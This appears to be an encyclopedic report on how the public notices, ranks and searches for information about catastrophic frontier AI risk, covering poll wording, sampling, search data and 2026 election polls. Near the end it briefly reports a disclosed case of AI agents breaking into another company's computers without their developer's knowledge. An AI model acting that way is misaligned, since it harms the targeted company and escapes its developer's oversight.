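# Public attention to the risks of frontier AI: who looks for information, who does not, and why

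## What counts as attention to frontier AI risk, and how is it measured?

Public attention to the risks of frontier AI is the extent to which ordinary people notice, worry about and look into the possibility that the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Pollsters and academics have been asking about it since the late 2010s, and the answers are hard to reconcile. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a June 2026 poll in which a quarter of US voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. These voters may be indifferent, as the title says, but someone who can name only two issues and has bills to pay can leave AI out and still care about it. The two questions measure different things, namely how likely voters think extinction is and which issues they rank highest.

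Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The large models behind assistants such as ChatGPT count as frontier AI only while they lead the field. Single-purpose tools such as spam filters are excluded. The large-scale risks of frontier AI include what researchers call loss of control, in which a system pursues unintended aims and its operators cannot stop it. They also include misuse, such as designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid, and the accidental failure of a system in charge of something important. The most extreme is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

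Much of the concern about AI that people report in polls is about more immediate issues than catastrophe, such as work and privacy. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that half of US adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. Neither figure measures concern about catastrophe, though either could appear under a headline about "AI fears". The worries also differ because workers can guess at their own risk of job loss when they see a colleague's job disappear, but people have no past human extinction on which to base a guess.

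### Six things that pass for attention

Writers on public opinion often treat several states of mind and one kind of behaviour as the same thing, but any one of these can occur in a person without the others.

| Term | Meaning | A person who has it without the next |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Meeting information about the risk, whether or not one looked for it | A driver who hears a radio item about an AI warning and retains none of it |
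| Awareness | Having the idea that AI could cause catastrophe | A filmgoer who knows the story of machines turning on people and files it under fiction |
| Concern | The worry people report when a survey asks them about the risk | A respondent who ticks "somewhat concerned" and would never have raised the subject |
| Salience | How high the issue ranks against others competing for a person's attention or vote | A voter who puts AI first because her brother talks of little else, and has looked nothing up |
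| Information seeking | Deliberate effort to learn about the risk, by searching, reading or asking | A man who watches three videos on AI doom and comes away with a false idea of what the systems can do |
| Knowledge | Accurate beliefs about the systems, the risk and the arguments over it | (Last in the list, but an engineer can know the case for alarm, think it wrong and feel no concern) |

In most surveys, "awareness" means having heard of AI at all, which is much weaker than having the idea that it could cause a catastrophe. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that 95% of UK adults had heard of AI by August 2023. Using AI tools is not a good measure of attention either, because people may not know that the tools use AI. The review cites an international survey from October 2022 in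 which 68% of adults had used common AI-enabled tools and 41% did not know that the tools used AI.

Concern is the most ambiguous of the six. Dreksler and colleagues point out that a person who reports being concerned about a risk may mean that she expects it to happen, or only that it would be terrible if it did. She may also be thinking of the risk to herself or to society, and few survey questions specify which. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked the same 2,519 US adults about both in October 2025, and 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 24.1% saw it as that risky for themselves.

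Existing research also provides far more evidence about people's opinions on AI than about whether they worry about it or try to learn more. The GovAI review draws on a database of AI survey questions from 2014 to 2023, and 88% of the questions in its public opinion studies dealt with what people believe about AI or how they judge it. Another 7% dealt with behaviour and 4% with emotions.

### Asking people

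Most figures on AI risk come from prompted questions, which describe a danger and offer a set of answers. These questions measure how people react to an idea, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone had it beforehand, because the question supplies it. Some respondents also tend to answer "yes" whatever the subject, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Dreksler and colleagues cite work by Pew researchers in which 4 to 7% of respondents from opt-in online sources gave bogus answers that were systematically skewed towards the positive. Bogus answers at that rate are a minor problem for a result of 60%, but could make up half of a result under 10%.

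People without a view will often give one unless the survey lets them decline, and only 11% of the questions in the GovAI database offered an "I don't know" option. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, and 46% chose "don't know enough" from the listed answers. Quinnipiac also asked whether the government does enough to regulate AI, without explicitly offering such an option, and 13% gave no answer. The questions cover different subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the option, but it suggests that many survey percentages include people who would have preferred not to answer.

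Question wording can change the result several-fold. When the polling firm YouGov asked US adults in April 2023 how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, without setting a date, 17% said "very likely" and 27% said "somewhat likely", or 44% together. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a poll for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 US adults a similar question in the same month, but with time limits. Only 9% thought extinction from AI moderately likely or more within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Part of the gap must come from the dates, since people given no time limit may be thinking of the very distant future. Part probably comes from the answer scale. Elsey and Moss included "slightly likely", which suited people who saw a small but real chance, and most respondents chose either that or "not at all likely".

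The same two polls found different levels of worry. In YouGov's poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Elsey and Moss asked how much people worry in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on their own life and on society, and 28% said a fair amount or more. This figure is lower even though the question covered every kind of harm from AI, including extinction, most likely because it asked how much people actually worry day to day. When Elsey and Moss asked respondents to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

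These figures answer different questions, and no single one is the true figure. A person can consistently think extinction from AI somewhat likely at some point, unlikely within ten years and less likely than nuclear war, and never think about it in daily life. Readers go wrong when they treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, a post by 80,000 Hours, takes the 46% "at face value" and suggests that the fear may be becoming common enough for talk of it to no longer sound like science fiction. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity that regards AI as a leading extinction risk. The post's inference is tentative, but the daily-life figure gives it little support.

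How a pollster describes AI may also affect people's answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked US adults about computers that can think for themselves, and 9% expected more good than harm. Three months later, Elsey and Moss found that 48% did. They could not determine the cause, because their scale also had more steps, but they suggested that Monmouth's phrase may have made people think of hostile machines.

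Open questions can measure attention to AI without mentioning it. In the best-known series, *Most Important Problem*, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From March to September 2026, "advancement of computers/technology" never drew more than 1%. Half of the public told Pew Research Center that they were very concerned about AI in the economy, but that question mentioned AI. An open question about the nation's problems is a demanding and imprecise test of salience. People are more likely to name current problems than future dangers, and coders have to sort the replies into categories. Gallup's technology category could include both complaints about smartphones and fears of extinction, while a fear of losing work to AI might be counted under unemployment.

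A narrower open question comes closer to measuring awareness. In a German study that Dreksler and colleagues describe, almost 15,000 adults could write in their own words which AI issues had recently concerned them personally. Relatively few answers raised ethical issues, and the most common of these was whether AI can or should be kept under control. Because the question was about AI, the answers show which AI worries come to mind, but not how much AI concerns people compared with other subjects. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) used spoken answers instead, recorded from 1,087 US adults through their microphones. Spoken answers capture ambivalence that tick-box answers miss, but the results depend heavily on the judgment of whoever sorts the recordings.

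Polls that list issues come in two forms, which give very different impressions of public concern. When respondents rate each issue separately, they can say they are alarmed about all of them. In a March 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 66% of US voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, but nine other issues ranked higher, including inflation at 86% and healthcare at 81%. When respondents must choose their top one or two issues, as in Jain's poll, the results show their priorities but not whether they would have placed another issue third or twentieth.

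To measure exposure, pollsters ask people how much they have heard about a subject or how closely they have followed it in the news. The answers depend on respondents' memory and on their honesty about something that reflects well on them. Ipsos regularly includes an invented candidate in its political polls. Dreksler and colleagues note that in 2022, 6% of respondents claimed to know a great deal about this candidate and another 6% a fair amount. If only a small group says it follows AI risk "very closely", a fair number of its members may therefore not follow it at all.

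Quizzes avoid the problem of people overstating their knowledge. In 2023, 67% of US respondents told Ipsos that they had a good understanding of AI. When Zhang and Dafoe tested Americans in 2018, only 28% correctly classified Netflix or Amazon recommendations as using AI. People surely learned something in the five years between the surveys, but claimed and tested knowledge are plainly not the same. Catastrophic risk is harder to test because there is no agreed answer to the central question of how likely a catastrophe is. A quiz can check whether people know what AI developers have warned of, or what a given system has done, but a question about film recommendations measures very little of either.

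### Who answers

Survey results describe public attention accurately only if the respondents resemble the public. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a probability-based online panel of about 1,300 US adults, meaning that every member of the population had a known chance of selection. The July Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) drew 1,776 registered voters from opt-in web panels, which people sign up for themselves, and weighted them by age, income, education, party and other traits to match the population. Weighting cannot correct for differences that pollsters did not measure, and people willing to spend time online answering surveys may well be more familiar with AI than the rest of the public.

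Many studies use weaker samples than weighted opt-in ones. Among the studies in the GovAI database with information on sampling, 18% used probability samples, 39% made some adjustment to an online sample, and 43% recruited online with no quotas or adjustments. The margin of error usually reported with a poll measures only random sampling error, not errors from skewed recruitment or loaded wording. For 1,000 respondents, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/1000), or about three percentage points.

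### Counting what people do

Search indices and page views record what people do, so they avoid the bias that leading questions and the wish to look good can introduce into surveys. Google Trends, the most familiar index, tracks a term's share of all searches relative to its own peak. Wikipedia publishes how often each of its articles is opened. These are the most direct measures of information seeking available on a large scale, but they don't show who is looking or why. Someone who searches for "AI risk" may be a worried parent, a student writing an essay or an insurance broker. Google Trends also doesn't show how many people searched, and page views can count the same reader several times. Neither source captures questions that people put to a chatbot or a friend. Searches often follow news stories, so a spike may reflect people who came across the subject by accident and then looked further,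 which makes it hard to separate exposure from seeking.

These records do offer continuity, which opinion research on AI has mostly lacked. In January 2025 Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. Since a change in wording can turn 44% into 9%, comparing two different polls taken a year apart can reveal almost nothing about whether worry has grown. Repeating a question removes most of that problem, even if the wording is imperfect. Annenberg Public Policy Center fielded its core AI items twice in 2026. Quinnipiac University has repeated its question on whose interests AI's leaders represent, and the share who said they did not know enough to answer fell from 54% in April 2025 to 46% in March 2026.

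## How many people know of the risk, and how high do they rank it?

### Naming AI without a prompt

The share of Americans who name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction has risen several-fold since 2022, at least among people who take paid surveys online. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the latest result in a series of surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise public awareness of existential risk ("xrisk"). Participants list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and the question doesn't mention AI. Anyone who lists AI or something close to it, such as "robots" or "computers", counts as aware, but "technology" doesn't qualify. The participants are 300 adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays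 people to take part in studies.

| Survey | Share naming AI | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | 2.1 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | 2.8 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 points | 2.7 |

The last column compares each change with its standard error, the typical size of the gap chance would produce between two random samples. With 300 people in each survey, the standard error of the latest change is √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300), or about 3.7 percentage points. The ten-point rise is 2.7 times that. If awareness had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The true rise could still be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

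The group also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is growing faster than before. The share rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. But both rates depend on the December 2025 survey. If its result was a little low by chance, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast. Allowing for this, the two rates differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. The evidence that awareness rose in 2026 is good, but the evidence that the rise sped up is much weaker.

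These calculations treat the participants as a random sample of US adults, which they are not. People who sign up to a survey website have probably seen more stories about AI than most. If that bias stayed the same from 2022 to 2026, the level would be too high but the trend would still be informative. But the bias may have changed, because different people may have joined Prolific over those years, or because news of AI incidents in the summer of 2026 may have reached heavy internet users first. Sample-size formulas don't account for either possibility. The Existential Risk Observatory warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little on its own, although its headline applies the figure to the US public.

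The coding rule can both undercount and overcount awareness. It misses people who know the argument about AI but think three other causes are more likely, as commenters pointed out when the Existential Risk Observatory published its December 2025 result. The author doubted that this mattered much, because few people have three other serious extinction worries. That seems hasty, since nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and asteroids are all familiar, and any three of them would fill the list. The rule can also overcount, because respondents have to give three answers, and someone who has written down two may add "robots" from a half-remembered film. The 34% is therefore closer to the share who place AI among the three most likely causes than to the share who have ever heard of the idea.

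### Worry when the pollster names the danger

Far more people express concern when a pollster raises the subject. Pollsters did so in four polls in September and October 2026, after AI company employees had warned of extinction and company heads had called for slower development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* report a survey by Public First, a London research firm, for Politico. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* carries Reuters' report on its poll with Ipsos, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* carries the Associated Press's report on its poll with the research centre NORC. Quinnipiac University published its own results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

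| Poll | Date in 2026 | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 US adults, online | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
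| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | US adults | Whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | October | US adults | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 8 in 10 say extremely or very important |

Only the Politico and Quinnipiac questions are about human survival. A respondent could worry about AI companies, as in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, because of fraud or lost jobs, and could want AI under human control because that sounds sensible. AP-NORC also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, which could reflect many different worries.

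People could answer yes to the two survival questions even if they thought the risk was small. Politico, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. That total combines the 26% who saw a "moderate" risk with the 37% who saw a significant risk or near-certainty. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, so a person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can honestly report being concerned. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race. This question covers all technologies, including AI, so concern should be at least as common as on a question about AI alone. The figure is probably lower partly because "will cause" is firmer wording and partly because the question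 didn't mention AI, though the polls also differ in date.

The 17% who told Public First that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are harder to take at face value. Some no doubt believe it, but careless or joking answers could account for a fair part of such a small group, and some people choose the most extreme answer to show they are angry about AI.

Some people who fear for human survival are thinking of humans misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll, published on 18 September, in which most Americans said they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

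The warnings of September may not have caused the alarm, because majorities had given similar answers before. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes one such survey, conducted by Yahoo/YouGov in October 2025. Answers to broader questions, repeated in the same words, changed little during 2026. In Quinnipiac's September release, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change no larger than the poll's three-point margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country in February and March, and 39% in June and July, a difference that could also be due to chance.

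General opinion of AI improved and then soured again between 2023 and 2026. In Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Yet the share of Prolific participants who named AI as an extinction risk nearly tripled between April 2023 and August 2026. Perhaps people have learned of another danger without changing their overall view of AI, which most of them use for everyday tasks. Or perhaps views have changed among Prolific participants but not among the wider public. Putting the open extinction question to a probability sample twice would help to decide between these explanations. The two recurring YouGov surveys that Our World in Data uses to follow attitudes over time ask about job automation and whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, not about catastrophe.

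### Ranking it against other issues

Expecting AI to cause human extinction seems to have had almost no bearing on whether voters in a 2026 poll treated AI as a leading issue. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain, its director of political data, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and that 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% both thought it likely and put AI in their top two. AI was therefore a top-two issue for roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely and about 5% of everyone else. The published percentages are too rounded to show whether these two shares really differ, but they can't be far apart.

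Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. An interview in the AP-NORC story fits this account. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern about AI was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also had catastrophe in mind, since he brought up *Terminator*, the film in which robots kill people, and said he didn't know where AI was heading.

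AI looks much more important when voters can rate every issue separately. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports how registered voters rated 16 issues before the November congressional elections. AI ranked eleventh, with 44% calling it very important to their vote. The economy led with 84%, followed by the future of democracy with 73% and healthcare with 68%. AI's position was fairly low, as Pew notes, but its share was close to those for abortion (46%), gun policy (45%), and environment and climate policy (41%), which American parties have fought over for decades. The question named only "artificial intelligence (AI)", so a voter who rated it very important may have had electricity bills or schoolwork in mind.

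Hardly anyone names AI when a survey asks about important issues without listing options. In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked voters an open question about which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026) reports that 29% named an economic issue, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% immigration, 5% healthcare, 4% foreign policy and 4% Donald Trump. Pew published only the answers that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI was not among them. Similarly, when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem, no more than 1% named technology at any point between March and September.

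Some polls about election issues can't measure how highly voters rank AI because they don't list it as an option. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) shows that in February the firm asked likely voters to choose their top concern from the economy, immigration, national security, healthcare, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change.

Gallup's last survey before the election is less clear on this point. Between 1 and 19 October, Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters by telephone how important each of 11 topics was to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) puts the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that 50% called the economy extremely important, 50% healthcare, 47% the war and about 40% immigration. Climate change came last with 29%. The UA.News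 article doesn't mention AI. If AI was one of the 11 topics, at least 29% of voters called it extremely important, but it still missed the top three. If it wasn't, the survey provides no evidence about AI.

### What the exit polls measured

The November exit polls appear to show a sudden rise in the importance of AI. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Data centres are the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for more than half of voters.

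Voters can call an issue a major factor in their vote without considering it a top priority. About nine in ten voters said that government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to exit-poll results published by CBS News. Asked to pick their most important issue from a list, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second. Data centres came up in a separate question, where people could name as many influences on their vote as they liked.

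People can also oppose a data centre without fearing a catastrophe. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports that 65% of adults in a nationally representative August survey of 1,000 opposed data centres in their communities. The researchers asked for reasons in people's own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, harm to the quality of local life in 15% and higher utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the companies behind it. One person in this group wanted AI "proven safe" before any large-scale use, which could refer to catastrophic risk, but the group could also include people who simply dislike technology firms.

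Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent both a wider fear of being replaced by AI and rising energy prices. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres, which gives some support for a link with wider attitudes. But the worries Steinhauser described are about jobs and energy bills. The exit polls show that a local, visible consequence of AI can influence a national election, but they did not measure how many voters had extinction or loss of control in mind.

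### How much people say they have heard

Most Americans say they followed the main AI story of September 2026, which was that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 69% said they had followed it, which may mean anything from reading several articles to seeing a headline. Some respondents probably exaggerated. When Ipsos asked about a candidate it had invented, 12% claimed to know the candidate. Even if as many exaggerated about the AI news, more than half of adults would still have noticed it.

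That is wide exposure for a story about the governance of a technology, yet a few per cent of people at most put AI first among the country's problems. Evidently a person can notice an alarming story and agree with its main point without changing their priorities. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

In two 2026 surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a broader question about how much people had heard, read or seen about AI. In February and March, 78% said at least a moderate amount, and in June and July 76% did. The share who said "a great deal" went from 27% to 23%. Neither change is large enough to mean much. The second survey ended on 19 July, so it can't show any effect of the September warnings. The question also covers AI of every kind, so a person who had seen only chatbot advertisements could truthfully give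 a high answer.

Individual answers were less steady than the totals. Most respondents took part in both Annenberg surveys, and the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean a perfect match in who had heard more and who had heard less. Some people must have started hearing more or less about AI between the surveys, but many were probably guessing, since it is hard to say how much one has heard about something that comes up everywhere. Self-reports like these can separate people who hear about AI constantly from people who rarely do, but they are much less useful for finer distinctions.

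### Who has heard more, and who worries more

Young adults say they have heard the most about AI. In Annenberg's June and July survey, 89% of people aged 18 to 29 said they had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 79% of those aged 30 to 49, 70% of those aged 50 to 64 and 69% of those aged 65 or over. Young adults were also the most pessimistic, and 47% of them expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of the oldest group.

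How much someone has heard about AI is a poor guide to how worried they are. The figures above might suggest that hearing more makes people more worried, but the same survey shows the opposite pattern when people are grouped by how much they use AI. Among heavy users, 91% had heard at least a moderate amount and 29% expected a negative impact, compared with 53% and 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. This is probably both because people who find AI helpful come to like it and because people who distrust it avoid using it.

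Other polls mostly agree that young adults have become warier of AI, but they differ on how much young adults' concern differs from that of older people. AP-NORC found higher concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among young adults kept rising into June 2026. But Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) describes a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in which 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, with similar levels at every age.

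A survey with narrower age bands suggests that young adults may differ among themselves in how they view AI. In Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026), people chose between a statement about the benefits of AI and one about its risks, including loss of privacy and misuse of data. Among those aged 18 to 24, 60% chose the risks statement, compared with only 37% of those aged 25 to 34, who preferred the benefits statement by a wide margin. Slightly more than half of people aged 55 and over chose the risks statement. A poll that combines everyone under 35 would miss the difference between the two youngest groups. However, none of these questions was about extinction, and the youngest adults have particular reason to worry about finding a first job.

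Party differences depend heavily on what the pollster asks. When Pew asked about a list of election issues, 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates and 34% of those who backed Republicans called AI very important. AI ranked ninth among the Democratic candidates' supporters and twelfth among the Republican candidates' supporters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in a September survey that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

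Public First grouped respondents by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, and The Blaze reports that 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The left was more likely to see a significant risk (26% to 17%) and about as likely to see a moderate one (29% to 27%). Together, the three answers account for 72% of the left and 61% of the right, so majorities on both sides see at least a moderate risk. Democrats and Republicans differ more over how much AI should matter in an election than over whether it could end humanity.

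It is hard to tell whether this divide is new. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed US adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, though the parties differed in their trust in scientists. The 20-point gap on Pew's list a year later suggests some movement, but the two surveys used different questions. The gap is also modest by American standards, since the parties differed by 51 points on environment and climate policy in the same Pew survey. Democrats had also heard a little more about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 81% of them reported hearing at least a moderate amount, compared with 72% of Republicans.

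The clearest difference by education is in concern about AI's effect on the environment, rather than the risks covered here. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, found that 45% of college graduates were at least very concerned about this effect, compared with 25% of people without a high school degree. Graduates may follow AI news more closely or care more about the environment in general, but the figures don't show which. Differences between men and women are also unclear. The Blaze complained that the Politico results it had seen gave no breakdown by sex, age or income.

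### Britain and Germany

Most of this evidence is American, and findings from elsewhere are hard to compare with it. For example, the GovAI review found that nearly all British adults had heard of AI by August 2023, but that finding is about awareness of the term, not of the danger.

The German study in the same review came closer to the dangers, since some participants raised human control of AI in their own words. The German researchers asked about AI and recorded which problems people mentioned, while the Existential Risk Observatory asks about extinction and records whether people mention AI. Someone who connects AI with extinction could easily say so in one survey and not in the other, so the small share of German answers about control doesn't show that Germans are less aware of the risk than the Americans on Prolific.

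### What people know

Pollsters rarely test knowledge of AI. The 2026 polls asked Americans what they expected, how worried they were and how much they had heard, but people can answer these questions while holding false beliefs about what AI systems do. CBS News notes that younger people more often report having a good understanding of AI. There is reason to doubt such reports, because what Americans claimed to understand did not match how they did in Zhang and Dafoe's earlier test.

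Even a simple test of what people know about catastrophic risk would need to cover the systems and arguments at issue. One question could be whether AI agents have ever broken into another company's computers without their developer's knowledge. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI disclosed such a case in the summer of 2026, so the question has a right answer. A person who followed the calls for a slowdown might know the answer, or might remember only that someone important was worried.

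Without such tests, the best clue is whether people's opinions are consistent. According to Android Central's report on the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey, most Americans thought that AI would destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of respondents must therefore have given both answers. The two beliefs are compatible if the danger comes from people who misuse AI, or from a system that causes a disaster without being smarter than its makers. They don't fit the scenario that many researchers fear most, in which AI outthinks the people trying to control it. Some of these respondents may have had misuse in mind, and others may never have considered the two ideas together before the survey.

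## How often do people look for information on their own?

Before 2026, people rarely searched for information about an AI catastrophe. Searches rose in spring 2023, when well-known researchers warned of extinction, and rose steeply in September 2026. But the starting level was so low that even the second rise may amount to a tiny share of all searches. Most of the evidence comes from Google Trends, whose numbers are easy to misread.

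### How Google Trends works

Google Trends uses a sample of searches that Google considers large enough to represent all searches. For each day, week or month, it calculates a term's share by dividing the searches for that term by all searches in the same place and period. It then divides each share by the highest share on the chart and multiplies by 100, so the highest point scores 100.

If a term makes up 10, 20 and 40 of every million searches in three successive months, the chart shows 25, 50 and 100. If the share jumps to 400 per million in the fourth month, that month becomes 100 and the first three shrink to about 3, 5 and 10. A spike at the end of a chart makes earlier changes look small. A term's score can also fall while the number of searches for it stays the same, if people search more for other things.

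A search term scores 100 at its own peak, however small that peak is. Hindustan Times' *UK sees spike in Google Searches for emergency supplies* reports on searches in October 2026, after the British government advised households to prepare for three days of disruption. Searches for "emergency kit" rose 180% on the previous three months to reach 100. Searches for "emergency candles" rose more than 5,000%, also reaching 100.

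Percentage increases also don't show how common a search is. A rise of 5,000% multiplies a term's share of searches by 51, so a term that made up one search per million would still make up only about 0.005% of searches. People make more than 5 trillion Google searches a year, or about 14 billion a day, according to Think with Google, the company's marketing site. At that volume, a 5,000% rise would take a term with one search per million from about 14,000 searches a day worldwide to 700,000, and a term with one search per billion from 14 a day to 700.

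Google's *Find related searches* explains that Google Trends shows the word "Breakout" instead of a percentage when searches for a term have grown by more than 5,000%. A news report of a rise of "more than 5,000%" may therefore be quoting this label, which gives only a minimum. Many trivial terms get the label, including "jorts" (a kind of denim shorts) and "bunnies on a trampoline" in 2025.

Google Trends shows a term with very few searches as 0, and the small random fluctuations it adds to protect privacy can look like spikes when hardly anyone is searching. Users must also choose their terms in advance, so a journalist who enters a frightening question will see whether searches for it rose, but not the hundreds of other questions that rose as much. An exact phrase such as "will AI kill us all" misses anyone who typed "is AI dangerous". Google's broader "topics" group related searches together,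 but Google decides which searches belong.

### The level before 2026

The best way to interpret these scores is to compare a term with something familiar. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, did this for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He looked at searches about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Over ten years, worldwide searches on the topic rose from about the level of "digital scent technology" to about that of "colonization of the moon". They roughly quadrupled in the last two of those years, but the subject was still obscure.

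Far more people searched for AI itself. Between the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and Stewart's article in February 2023, Americans searched for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift, though only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle. Searches for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rose about fifteenfold and reached the level of searches for Samsung. Stewart, who judged the charts by eye, couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's release had affected searches about alignment.

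The available estimates of how many searches people make are poor. The News International's *AI anxiety rankings* reports a study of 47 AI-related search terms by VIP-Grinders, a commercial website. The study used Keyword Planner, a Google tool that estimates search volumes for advertisers. It found that Americans searched for "AI in healthcare" about 250,000 times a year, and for whether AI will take over the world a little over a third as often, or roughly 90,000 times. That is about one search a year for every 3,000 US adults. People can word the same question in many other ways, so the real level of interest must be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to be common.

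The study's state figures give reason to doubt its other numbers. California, New York, Texas, Vermont and Wyoming together account for about 1.14 million searches a year, more than the study's total of 1.13 million for the whole country. The ten states with the most searches per person are also the ten with the fewest people. The tool probably rounds up small numbers, which would inflate the rate in small states, though the pattern could be real. The national estimate for a single phrase may be less affected, but it is a rough guide at best.

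### Spring 2023

The first large wave of public warnings began in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026). A week later, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that developers should stop training such systems altogether.

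In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google and warned of AI's dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be taken as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026) reports that hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the top US AI companies.

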